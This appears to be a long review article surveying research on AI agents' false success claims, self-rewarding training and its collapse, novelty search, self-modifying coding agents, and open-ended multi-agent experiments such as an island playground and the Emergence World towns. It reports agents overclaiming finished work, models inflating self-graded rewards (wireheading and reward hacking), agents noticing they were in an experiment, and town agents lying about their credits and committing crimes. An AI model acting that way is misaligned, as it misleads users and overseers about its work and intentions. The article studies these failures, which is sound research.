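Model judges were poor at spotting false success on τ²-bench. In random pairs of one false and one real success, the best judge rated the false one more suspicious 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to treat confident language as evidence that the agent had finished. A simple statistical program trained on word patterns scored 83% on tasks it hadn't seen. However, its score fell below 70% when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or vice versa,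 so a company would have to train it on its own conversations.

These results complicate Park and Choi's explanation. Advani's judges could read the agent's actions and the replies from the company's systems, and giving them the full task specification made little difference. They had much of the evidence they needed but didn't use it well. A judge needs access to the evidence, but it may still fail to notice that one database update is missing in a long conversation. The judges were older models, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer ones may do better.

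False claims are still common among newer agents. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review collections of files. One task was a security audit of a billing service. Every collection was small enough for the model to take in at once. A program searched each session's log and counted a file as read if the log contained even one line unique to that file.

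The agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed in its final report that the review was complete or did not mention the gap. The rate was lowest for Claude Opus 5, at 59%, and highest for GPT-5.6 Luna, at 96%.

Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 77%, but their users at least knew that someone still had to finish the review. The tasks were deliberately demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so these rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

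Training may be partly responsible. If a grader sees only the final report, a confident account of unfinished work can receive a higher reward than an honest one. OpenAI explained false claims by its o3 model this way and reduced them by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. Yet the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues did not directly test what caused this.

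Agents can also underestimate their progress. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, told agents on τ²-bench to end every message to the customer with a label for the stage of the task, then compared the labels with the actual state of the system. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 labeled the stage correctly at least 87% of the time before they had changed anything and after they had finished, but at most 12% of the time in between. When they were wrong, they usually named a stage they had already passed.

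GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, often labelled finished tasks as unfinished. After Wang, Wang and Wu corrected for a formatting error, its labels were right every time in the middle of a task but only 48% of the time after completion. Some of the wrong labels may reflect a different understanding of "completed", because several agents seemed to wait for the customer to confirm that the problem was gone. Even so, software that relied on the labels would keep running after the work was done.

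### Reviewing an answer without knowing whether it is right

Before agents worked for hours at a time, researchers encountered a simpler form of this problem in self-correction, where a model answers a question, reviews its answer and then answers again. Several early studies reported large gains from this. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of the gains depended on using an answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

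| Model, school mathematics problems | First answer | Corrected with answer key | Corrected twice without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |

With the answer key, the model never had to reconsider a correct answer, so its accuracy couldn't fall. The key had the same function as the signup evaluator in Park and Choi's experiment, which protected a good version of the site from later changes. Without the key, GPT-3.5 spoiled more answers than it fixed. The risk was greater for GPT-4, which began with about 20 right answers for every wrong one.

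These models are long out of date, and later work is more favourable to self-correction. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in models' reasoning and found that a range of open-weight models often corrected them before giving an answer. Correcting an error partway through reasoning is a somewhat different skill from reconsidering a finished answer, which is what Huang and colleagues tested. Neither result shows whether an agent can judge an outcome it can't observe.

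Huang and colleagues also had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers. After nine responses, debate scored 83.0% on the mathematics problems, while taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%. Agreement among a model's own answers can therefore help indicate which one is right, and researchers have since used it as a training reward.

### Rewards that a model gives itself

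A model that grades its own answers to produce its reward can most easily increase that reward by grading more generously. Africa and Ting (2025) tested this with two small models on three tasks in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task better. When the models' own grades determined their rewards, the grades rose substantially without a matching rise in accuracy, especially for summaries, where quality is harder to define. Separating the grades from the reward reduced the inflation, though some overconfidence remained. Africa and Ting warn that this separation may not be enough for a model that understands how people use its grades, since it could inflate them to influence a decision about its deployment.

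Majority voting makes the reward harder to inflate in this way, because the model never states a grade. *TTVS* (2026) sets out the usual method. The model answers the same question N times, and the software takes the most common answer, y*, as if it were correct:

y* = the answer a that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

rᵢ = 1 if aᵢ = y*, and 0 otherwise

Here aᵢ is the final answer of attempt i, and 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 when the two answers match. A training algorithm such as GRPO then uses these rewards as if they came from a checker.

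Voting helps because a vote can be more accurate than a single answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. A majority vote over nine independent attempts will be right about 73% of the time. *SeRL* (2025) describes the aim as training the model until one response is as accurate as the vote of many. Users then pay for one attempt instead of many.

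The same arithmetic makes voting less accurate than a single attempt when the model is usually wrong. If the model picks the right answer only 40% of the time, a majority vote over nine attempts will be right about 27% of the time. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, five give the same wrong answer and three give the right one. The wrong attempts each earn a reward of 1 and an advantage of +0.77, while the correct attempts each get an advantage of −1.29. Training then makes the wrong answer more likely, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin.

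### From agreement to collapse

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under this kind of reward, training moves the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) extends the point to other rewards based on a model's own confidence, which all sharpen preferences the model already has. This improves results when the answers the model is confident in tend to be correct, but in the experiments every method eventually collapsed, and changing the training settings didn't prevent it. Such rewards may still be useful for short training that draws out what a model already knows.

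A collapsed model can earn the maximum reward with answers unrelated to the questions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model after 846 steps of training on science questions. On a question about preparing a sugar solution, the model's reasoning correctly reached 68.4 grams, but its final answer was 0. It also answered 0 to a question about the maximum speed of a wheel. Every attempt agreed, so every attempt earned a reward of 1, and GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from.

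A model can settle on one answer for unrelated questions even though each question has its own vote. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) attributes this to shared weights. When an answer wins the vote on one question, training changes weights that the model also uses for the others, so the same answer can become more likely there too. The paper proposes leaving the final answer out of the update and training only the reasoning that led to it.

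Training on more questions can also make collapse more likely, even though more data usually makes training safer. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites an earlier finding that training was stable with up to 128 questions, while sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. The paper proposes that questions reinforce one another through a shared direction of change. When the researchers removed this direction, the collapse stopped, and it returned when they put the direction back.

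Researchers still disagree about when training on votes can replace training on correct answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that if the errors in the votes across a batch of questions have no common component, they should largely cancel out, and the model can still improve on average. This is compatible with the evidence of collapse, since the danger comes from errors that push in the same direction. A developer without any correct answers would find it hard to know which kind of errors the votes contain.

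Several remedies restore some outside information. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), using the correct answers to identify wrong votes substantially reduced collapse. Developers without an answer key can't do this for every question, but they could pay for correct answers to some.

*JURY-RL* (2026) still uses a vote, but it sends the most common answer to a formal verifier and gives the model the normal reward only if the verifier confirms that answer. If the check is inconclusive, the method penalises the majority answer and spreads some reward among the others, so that training doesn't reinforce an unproven consensus. Checking only the most common answer reduces the computation needed, but the method works only for questions whose answers a formal verifier can check.

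## Why leave an agent's goal open, and what does it then do?

A test suite, a signup count and a majority vote all score an agent on whether it reaches a result someone wants. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that on hard problems such a score can keep a search from ever finding that result.

Unlike reward hacking, this problem can arise even when the score measures the goal accurately, because the steps towards a goal often don't look like progress. Lehman and Stanley's example is a finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, they have to push their fingers together first, which would lower a score for pulling them apart. Lehman and Stanley call such an objective "deceptive" and the intermediate steps it fails to reward "stepping stones".

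Stanley gives an example from Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures by choosing which ones the software should vary next. Visitors had bred a picture of a skull. A program that tried to breed the same picture by favouring whatever looked most like it still had terrible results after 30,000 generations. The pictures that led to the skull didn't look like skulls, and people had picked them because they were interesting for other reasons. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* concludes more generally that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful its score is for deciding which way to go.

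### Rewarding behaviour for being new

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, scores each candidate by how much its behaviour differs from what the search has already found:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the candidate's behaviour, μᵢ is the i-th most similar behaviour on record, and the sum runs over the k most similar ones. The record includes the current candidates and an archive of earlier ones that were highly novel when they first appeared. The designer decides what counts as behaviour and how to measure the distance between two behaviours. If k is 3, a candidate whose nearest behaviours are at distances of 2, 3 and 4 has a novelty of 3, while one whose nearest are at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 has a novelty of 0.2.

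Their main test used a simulated robot in a maze. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly picked the highest-scoring neural networks, made altered copies, and let each copy steer the robot for a fixed time. Several dead ends came close to the goal. One version of the algorithm scored each network by how near the goal the robot finished, so it favoured robots that got stuck in those dead ends. A second version, novelty search, scored each network only by how far its robot finished from where other robots had finished, so another robot stuck in the same dead end earned very little. A third version scored networks at random.

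| Maze | Solved with novelty | Solved with closeness to goal | Solved with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |

On the medium maze, novelty search was about three times as fast as scoring by closeness to the goal. On the hard maze, the robot had to move well away from the goal before it could reach it, and scoring by closeness worked no better than scoring at random. Novelty search did better than random scoring, which shows that it does more than explore at random. In a second test, with two-legged robots, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres when the score was the distance covered. The distance score can favour a robot that falls a long way forward over one that has begun to step.

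*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) repeated the maze test and again found that novelty search nearly always succeeded, 49 times on the medium maze and 48 times on the hard one. On two even harder mazes, it succeeded 39 and 24 times.

Novelty search still had a success criterion. The software ended the search when a robot finished within five units of the goal, but it didn't use the goal to choose which robots to keep. The designers also built their knowledge into the search when they defined behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, so that robots in opposite corners could count as identical, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

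### New but not useful

The obvious objection to rewarding novelty is that new behavior can be useless. A support agent rewarded only for novelty could write every reply in a different style and never solve a customer's problem.

In the maze with two missing walls, for example, the robot could leave and earn a high score by stopping somewhere new in the empty space outside, which taught it nothing about getting past walls. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) states more generally that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains". Scoring the robot by its closeness to the goal did no better in the open maze, so the failure is not a reason to return to the objective. It does suggest that novelty search worked in the closed mazes partly because the walls left few useless things to try.

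Lehman and Stanley acknowledge these limits. Novelty search doesn't reward refining a solution it has already found, so they suggest using it to find a rough solution and then using an objective to improve that solution. They also note that a search could spend a very long time finding new places in the maze to stop, which nobody would find interesting. They warn against concluding that novelty search is better than searching for an objective.

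Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a definition that excludes some kinds of useless novelty. An observer watches a system produce a sequence of artifacts, such as aircraft designs or programs. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer predicts artifact T and makes an error, or loss, of ℓ(t, T). The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

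- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is an even later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

E is the expected value. The first condition means that an observer who stopped learning would always encounter something harder to predict later. The second means that seeing more of the sequence always helps. A television showing only random static fails the first condition because once the observer has learned the noise's overall pattern, there is nothing new to learn. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels fails the second because the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

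Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended depends on who is observing it and for how long. A system that designs aircraft could be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which can't learn from the designs, or for an alien who already knows everything about flight. AdA, an agent that learned an expanding set of tasks in a simulated world, kept producing novelty for about a month of training before levelling off.

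An open-ended system can still have a fixed criterion. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended, although it trained by playing Go against itself to win, because it kept finding strategies that surprised human experts and that they could learn from. Their definition doesn't require the artifacts a system produces to be useful. The observer's loss function determines which features of an artifact matter, so someone still has to decide what is interesting.

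### An archive of imperfect agents

A system can also use a benchmark to measure usefulness while keeping low-scoring variants as stepping stones to better ones. Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

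Their system starts with one simple coding agent and builds an archive of its descendants. Each round has four steps:

1. The software picks a parent from the archive.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts benchmark tasks and joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

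The weights of the underlying language model never change, so all improvements come from the surrounding code, such as better editing tools. An agent is more likely to be chosen as a parent if it has a high score and few children. For example, an agent that solves 30% of tasks and has one child can be more likely to be chosen than one that solves 40% and has seven. Every agent in the archive can still be chosen, which preserves ideas that only become useful later, like the low-scoring method that led to the Station's best result on RNA.

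After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The full system beat both a version that always built on the latest agent instead of keeping an archive and a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Both the archive and the self-modification therefore seem to have helped.

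The Darwin Gödel Machine lets agents choose their next feature, but they can't change the benchmark that measures their success or the rules for choosing parents. The system doesn't measure how interesting an agent is, and only its preference for parents with few children pushes it towards neglected ideas. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at the benchmark also gets better at modifying itself, since both are coding tasks. They chose SWE-bench Verified believing that every task in it was solvable, but OpenAI's later audit contradicted this.

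The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search with a measure for a whole clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. This makes sense if low-scoring agents can be stepping stones to better ones, because an agent's own score is then a poor predictor of what its descendants will achieve.

### Thirteen agents on an island

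Novelty search needs a designer to define novelty, and the Darwin Gödel Machine needs a benchmark. A language model might need neither, because it has learned from human writing what people tend to find interesting, as Hughes and colleagues point out.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) examined what such an agent does without a task, a reward or a measure of novelty. The MIT team connected Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island. They ran 13 copies of this agent, which they named Eko, for 30 hours each, with no contact between the copies.

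The island has twelve cubes, a rock, a ring, and platforms of different heights, the tallest of which is called the Spire. Eko receives the position of every object as text. It can move, jump and stop, and it can pick up, place or throw things. If the rock lands hard enough, new cubes appear, but nobody told the agents this.

Every hour, the software restored the island and cleared the agent's conversation. Only the agent's own files survived, mainly a log of events and a file of knowledge and techniques. Whenever Eko stopped, it received an automatic message to continue "doing whatever you want to do". Cloos and colleagues added the resets because agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The 30 hours of steady activity therefore depended partly on this arrangement.

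The agents stacked towers, climbed platforms, arranged cubes into pictures and used the ring as a basketball hoop. Eight of the 13 reached the Spire, and four built towers at least ten blocks high. Agent 12 never went onto a platform. It spent most of its time making pictures on the ground, choosing a new subject each hour, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat. Some agents rested, answering each automatic message with a single dot.

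The agents often set themselves challenges with arbitrary rules. One agent surrounded a monument with eight cubes and tried to hop all the way around it without touching the ground. Another tried to put a cube on each of the island's eleven platforms in one session. Agent 9 tested whether a block goes higher when thrown in mid-jump than when thrown from the ground at the same settings.

An agent that sets its own goals also has to decide whether it has met them. Agent 10 set itself the goal of juggling two blocks and wrote a program to do it. The program reported ten successful cycles out of ten, so the agent recorded the achievement in its memory and built a monument to it. It then tried 50 cycles, and the program reported 50 successes in 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. Only because the timing was impossible did the agent realise that the program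 had been grabbing the blocks again just after releasing them. It cancelled its record and tried again under stricter rules. Its first verdict was a false success of the kind common among customer-service agents.

Cloos and colleagues argue that this behaviour shows four signs of play: the agents invent unnecessary rules, return to activities in new forms, engage in make-believe, and pursue goals for their own sake without committing to them firmly. This claim does not cover whether the agents enjoy what they do. UNN's news report *AI agents were left alone without any tasks* quotes a cognitive scientist at Berkeley who was impressed but thought the evidence did not establish that the models were playing.

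### Other models and a plainer prompt

Cloos and colleagues compared three Claude models by having Claude Opus 5 rate their transcripts for the four signs of play, with the models' names removed. Over ten hours, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5 on each sign, with Sonnet 4.5 in between. Each score is a sum over separate episodes, so it reflects the amount of playful activity as well as its quality.

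The team also ran five agents with GPT-5.5 in Codex and five with Kimi K2.6 in Kimi Code. Both groups did a much narrower range of things. Only one Codex agent reported building a tower, and no Kimi agent reported laying out a pattern on the ground. The Codex agents spent more of their time resting or working on their files. The coding software changed along with the model, so the models may not explain the whole difference.

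In the main experiment, a file called SOUL.md described Eko as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring, so Eko might have explored simply because it was following that description. To test this, Cloos and colleagues ran five more Opus 4.7 agents without the file and with a much shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

The file is therefore unlikely to explain most of the behaviour, although a moderate effect could go undetected in five runs. The agents still had other cues, including the automatic messages. The template for the knowledge file also included instructions to record techniques, label hypotheses and note what would confirm or refute them, which is close to an instruction to experiment. And because the agents could only move, jump and handle objects, they had few ways to be active other than climbing, building and throwing.

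### Four tasks with scores

Cloos and colleagues then gave each of the 13 agents four tasks, with one hour per task on a fresh island. For comparison, they gave the same tasks to 13 newcomers, otherwise identical agents whose memory files contained only the original templates.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
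| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | more than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | similar | similar |

Both groups used the same model weights, so any advantage had to come from the memory files. To find out which entries mattered, the team deleted all mentions of one piece of knowledge from an agent's files, then ran the edited and original versions five times on each task.

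Without the entries about making cubes with the rock, Agent 2 built two towers on average instead of six. The original twelve cubes allow at most two. Its results on the other tasks didn't change. Agent 1 had learned to throw while jumping, and without that knowledge it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. But it got more objects onto the Spire, probably because it went back to carrying them up and placing them, which was slower but more reliable.

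Some entries were wrong. Agent 7 had recorded that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. Deleting this belief significantly improved its score for the tallest tower. Agent 12 had marked as "verified" the claim that jumping barely lifts it off the ground, and had advised its future self not to waste time on climbing. It never reached a platform in its 30 free hours or in the tests, and even a task that required climbing did not correct it. An agent that believes an activity is pointless stops trying it, so it may never discover its mistake.

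Each deletion changed performance on the relevant task, which is strong evidence that the written notes carried specific skills. But the deletions cover only three agents, which the researchers selected, so they don't show how often notes help or harm.

Six agents discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump keeps the speed of the jump and flies much higher. This surprised Cloos and colleagues, who hadn't known the island allowed it. Codex, which wrote much of the island's code from their description, had added the rule without being asked.

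### What the scores can show

The experiment compares 30 hours of free exploration with no experience. Newcomers had to spend part of their hour learning the controls, which would have given almost any experienced agent an advantage. Cloos and colleagues did not include agents that had practised assigned tasks for 30 hours, so the results can't show whether free exploration teaches more than practice with a goal.

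The researchers also demonstrated the benefit with four tasks that they chose and scored. These tasks rewarded towers, throws and access to the Spire, but not Agent 12's pictures or Agent 10's juggling, so the experiment doesn't measure what those activities were worth. The researchers had also built the rock's cube-making rule into the island to see whether agents would find it, and the first task rewarded those who had. Leaving the goal open during exploration postponed choosing a success criterion until someone wanted to know whether the exploration had been useful.

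One newcomer's transcript suggests that some free exploration can help even when an agent already has a goal. The agent built two five-block towers, announced that this was the maximum possible with twelve cubes, and considered the task complete. When automatic messages kept it going, it began trying things that looked interesting. It noticed an extra cube near the rock, threw the rock to see whether more would appear, and went on to build at least five towers.

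### Whose goals were they?

Nobody told the agents to juggle or draw butterflies, but they may have got those ideas from their training data. Bowling, basketball and constellations are familiar human interests, and the text used to train language models covers all of them. Cloos and colleagues argue that memorised examples can't fully explain the behaviour, because the island was new and the agents learned facts about it that later proved useful. Their argument is convincing for the facts the agents learned, but less so for the activities they chose, which could still come largely from training.

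The comparisons between models support the same conclusion. Removing the description of Eko as curious made no clear difference, while switching to another model and its software greatly narrowed what the agents did. These goals can fairly be called "self-set" because no person assigned them during the run, but that doesn't make them independent of the people who trained the model.

Agents could also choose differently if they know they are being watched. In early runs, before the team isolated the agents properly, some agents read the island's source code or came across other runs. Some worked out that they were in an experiment and wrote notes about what it might be testing. Isolation removed those clues, but agents could still have guessed that they were in an experiment.

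The software engineer changkun reports a much more repetitive result in *AI Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*. He gave coding agents an empty computer and told them only to decide for themselves what to do. Each run lasted 42 rounds, and in each round the agent set a new goal based on what it had already built. Each time he restarted from scratch, Claude built Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules, and Codex built a to-do app, though the programming language sometimes changed.

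This informal report doesn't give the number of restarts, and changkun lists several limitations himself. He used the same model versions throughout, and a computer with a terminal strongly suggests writing software. Still, the report shows that an agent with complete freedom can make the same choice every time. The island agents had more varied histories, perhaps because the objects around them suggested more things to do, but they too returned to a shared set of towers, patterns and sports.

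By the end of the 42 rounds, both coding agents had produced software too tangled to maintain. In a further comparison, changkun told Claude to spend roughly 80% of its effort improving existing work and 20% exploring new possibilities. With this guideline, Claude stayed with the same subject but moved on to more advanced mathematics, whereas without it Claude kept adding shallow features to its simulator.

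## What have experiments with groups of agents in open worlds shown?

The agents on the island and on changkun's empty computers worked alone, so they had only their own notes and results to rely on. In a group, an agent also reads the others' conclusions. This can expose a mistake, but it can also lead several agents to accept a claim that none of them has properly tested.

### The Open Station

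After trying the Station on scored research tasks, Chung and Du ran a version with no research objective, which they called the Open Station. Its Codex, the document new agents read to learn the Station's purpose, contained little more than "There is no task, no mandate, and no user." Five agents ran for 700 ticks, each on a different model: Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 4, GPT-5 and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5. They could still run code, save files, write to one another and publish in the archive, but Chung and Du had switched off the reviewer that rejected weak papers in the scored Stations.

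The agents spent the first 90 ticks agreeing on ways to communicate, name things and keep records. Everything an agent reads or writes in the Station uses part of its token budget, and an agent that exceeds the budget loses its session. The agents later found that the same action could use very different numbers of tokens at different times.

The cause was an ordinary feature of the software, which added a message about each public action to every other agent's context, the text that a model has to process. Suppose each message is 500 tokens long. If all five agents act publicly in one tick, each receives four messages and uses 2,000 tokens to process them. If only one agent acts publicly, each of the others uses 500.

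The agents couldn't read the Station's source code, and between ticks 189 and 450 they settled on a different explanation, that the cost of an action depended on the hidden internal state of the agent performing it. They called the changing costs the Station's "metabolism" and went on to conclude that the Station was alive, remembered what they did and expressed its condition through token costs.

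After tick 450, the agents turned this belief into rules. They classified each agent as "active" or "clean" and allowed only one active agent per tick. Only that agent could do anything substantial, such as publishing in the archive. The spikes in token cost became much smaller, and the agents took this as proof that they had understood the Station.

### Why the ritual seemed to work

The website agent in Park and Choi's experiment only announced success, whereas these agents changed their behaviour and saw a quantity that mattered to them, their costs, improve. The rule also solved a real problem, since fewer public actions meant fewer messages. Their mistake was in what they inferred from the improvement. Costs would be expected to fall whether the Station was alive or was an ordinary message system, so the fall gave no reason to prefer either explanation.

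A different test could have separated the two. One agent could have done a lot of private work, such as writing notes for its own lineage, while the others stayed quiet. If public messages caused the spikes, the other agents' costs would not have changed. Chung and Du report no such test.

They blame the agents' belief on two things. First, unsupported claims spread easily, because developers train current models to be helpful and agreeable and the Open Station's history contains no conflicts between agents. Second, nothing outside the group corrected those claims. The second point needs qualification, because the token costs came from outside the agents' discussions and the agents could run experiments in code. But once their explanation had produced a useful rule, they had no reason to look for another explanation.

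Agents in the scored Stations were agreeable too. At tick 353 of a run on batch integration, Praxis II, an agent using GPT-5, posted three ideas for getting past a long plateau. Two other agents replied with praise, and both favoured treating different components of the data separately, which Praxis II promised to test. Meanwhile, Praxis II had raised its own score from 0.7237 to 0.7335 with another of the three ideas, mixing cells from different experiments more freely where the cells are densely packed. That idea led to the Station's best result 13 ticks after the first post, and the code was still in use more than 1,000 ticks later. The idea the other agents preferred may also have helped, but Chung and Du's abridged record doesn't include a score for it. Still, the agents could use scores rather than their own enthusiasm to decide what to keep.

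### Three Stations, one subject

Consciousness was the main theme of the Open Station. The Nexus lineage, which used Claude Opus 4.1, acted as the group's philosopher, while the Axiom lineage, which used GPT-5, maintained shared infrastructure and conventions. Nexus IV wrote, "We are consciousness studying itself." When Chung and Du started two more Open Stations, the agents in both also converged on consciousness.

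Much of this work looked like research. An agent might build a toy simulation, run it and claim that the output showed how consciousness works. The group could then record the output as a finding, but nothing connected it to the claim.

Three out of three is a striking result, but the environment may have encouraged it. Chung and Du designed the Station to give agents a sense of "self", with names, ancestors, limited lifespans and a room for reflection. These features can't fully explain the result, because the scored Stations had them too and the agents there wrote about RNA and Sokoban. But when agents have been told about their lineage and lifespan and have no other work to do, writing about themselves is an obvious choice.

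### What were the agents in Emergence World told to do?

Emergence AI, a startup that develops AI for businesses, built a simulated town called Emergence World and ran five copies of it for 15 days, each with ten agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 controlled all the agents in one town, Grok 4.1 Fast in another, Gemini 3 Flash in a third and GPT-5-mini in a fourth, while the fifth used a mixture of the four models. Each town had more than 40 locations, and the agents had more than 120 tools for moving around, talking, voting, writing, hugging, punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings.

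Accounts of the agents' goals differ. Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the company's own report, says that agents had goals related to their roles but "the environment as a whole did not have a goal". heise's *Research simulation*, a press report, says the agents in the mixed town had "shared tasks".

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the same company, reproduces the agents' prompts in full. Every agent was told that its ultimate goal was to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment". Each also had a role with its own long-term aim, such as the World Explorer, which was to map the town and publish what it found. The mixed town used the same roles and prompts as the others, so it had no special common task. People therefore set a goal in Emergence World, unlike in the Open Station, but it was too vague for a program to tell whether an agent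 had reached it.

The software enforced a much simpler condition. Each agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Agents start with three, and every few days they can present their recent achievements at the Victory Arch, where the others vote on who deserves a grant. Under the town's constitution, a claim of progress counts only if it is backed by a verifiable artifact or a repeatable demonstration, and every presentation must link to evidence.

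This was the closest thing to a success criterion for the agents' work, and the agents applied it themselves. The evidence could be a log of executed code or just a blog post, so an agent could win a grant by persuading its neighbours, who also wanted grants.

The prompts also gave agents a reason to commit crimes. Agents had to maintain a second level, called influence, which they could raise by getting a proposal accepted, writing a good blog post or posting on the town billboard. According to the prompt, they could also assert social dominance by punching or intimidating others, but physical violence was criminal. The designers foresaw that agents might publish low-effort blog posts to raise their influence, so they had a model review every post. They included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas and see what the agents would do.

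Several roles added to the pressure. The Conflict Mediator's role is to manufacture conflict, by means including "physical confrontations". The Resource Strategist may destabilise its rivals, and the Intel Specialist should take what it can. In the Grok town, the three agents whose roles most clearly invited trouble were the first to offend. The Intel Specialist punched the Conflict Mediator on the first day, and the Conflict Mediator punched back within the same minute. A little over an hour later, the Resource Strategist stole the Conflict Mediator's credits.

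### Five towns, five outcomes

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The crimes are punches, thefts and arson attacks that succeeded, as counted by Emergence AI. The other figures come from Akkil and colleagues.

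Violence probably didn't kill the agents in the Grok town, although Fortune (2026) reported the town's 183 crimes together with its extinction. Grok agents committed about 46 crimes a day before they died out, but Gemini agents committed crimes at about the same rate for all 15 days, and none of them died. Agents in Emergence World die only when their energy runs out or when the others vote to remove them, so a physical attack can't kill them. Theft could leave a victim unable to recharge, but that was true in both towns. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly broke any rules and died anyway, because they failed to do what survival required.

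In the mixed town, crime rose steeply and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint or that crime had reached saturation. A simpler explanation in Emergence AI's account is that crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died.

The Claude town had no deaths, no crimes and the most active government. However, 98% of its 332 votes were in favour, and Akkil and colleagues consider anything above 85% a sign of rubber-stamping. The voting rule may have inflated that figure. A proposal passes automatically once seven of the ten agents support it, and the proposer counts as a supporter without voting, so six votes in favour are enough. The Claude agents cast an average of 5.7 votes on each of their 58 proposals, so voting may often have ended before any opponents took part.

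Claude agents also told more lies than the other groups by raw count. Typically, an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits left and was about to shut down, while the town's records showed that it still had some. Some of the difference comes from how Akkil and colleagues counted. An agent that told the same lie to five others added five to the total, and the Claude town's 29 suspected deceptions came from about six episodes. Akkil and colleagues set aside 11 of the 29 because agents had declared them to be experiments on how false claims spread. The Claude agents also had nearly four times as long to tell lies as the Grok agents.

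A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged suspected deceptions, which Akkil and colleagues then checked against the records. In the mixed town, the records confirmed 12 of the 28 suspected deceptions and ruled out 7, while the other 9 could not be checked. Some of the false alarms were truthful complaints about thefts and fires, which the judge mistook for false accusations because it had no access to the records.

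Akkil and colleagues measured eleven aspects of each town, and which town did best depends on the aspect. In the mixed town, at least three agents had visited every building, and agents used a wider range of tools and published more than in any other town. But most of its population died. The agents' instructions included none of these measures, so the measures reflect the researchers' criteria for a good society, not whether the agents did what the prompt asked.

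### A resident who never arrived

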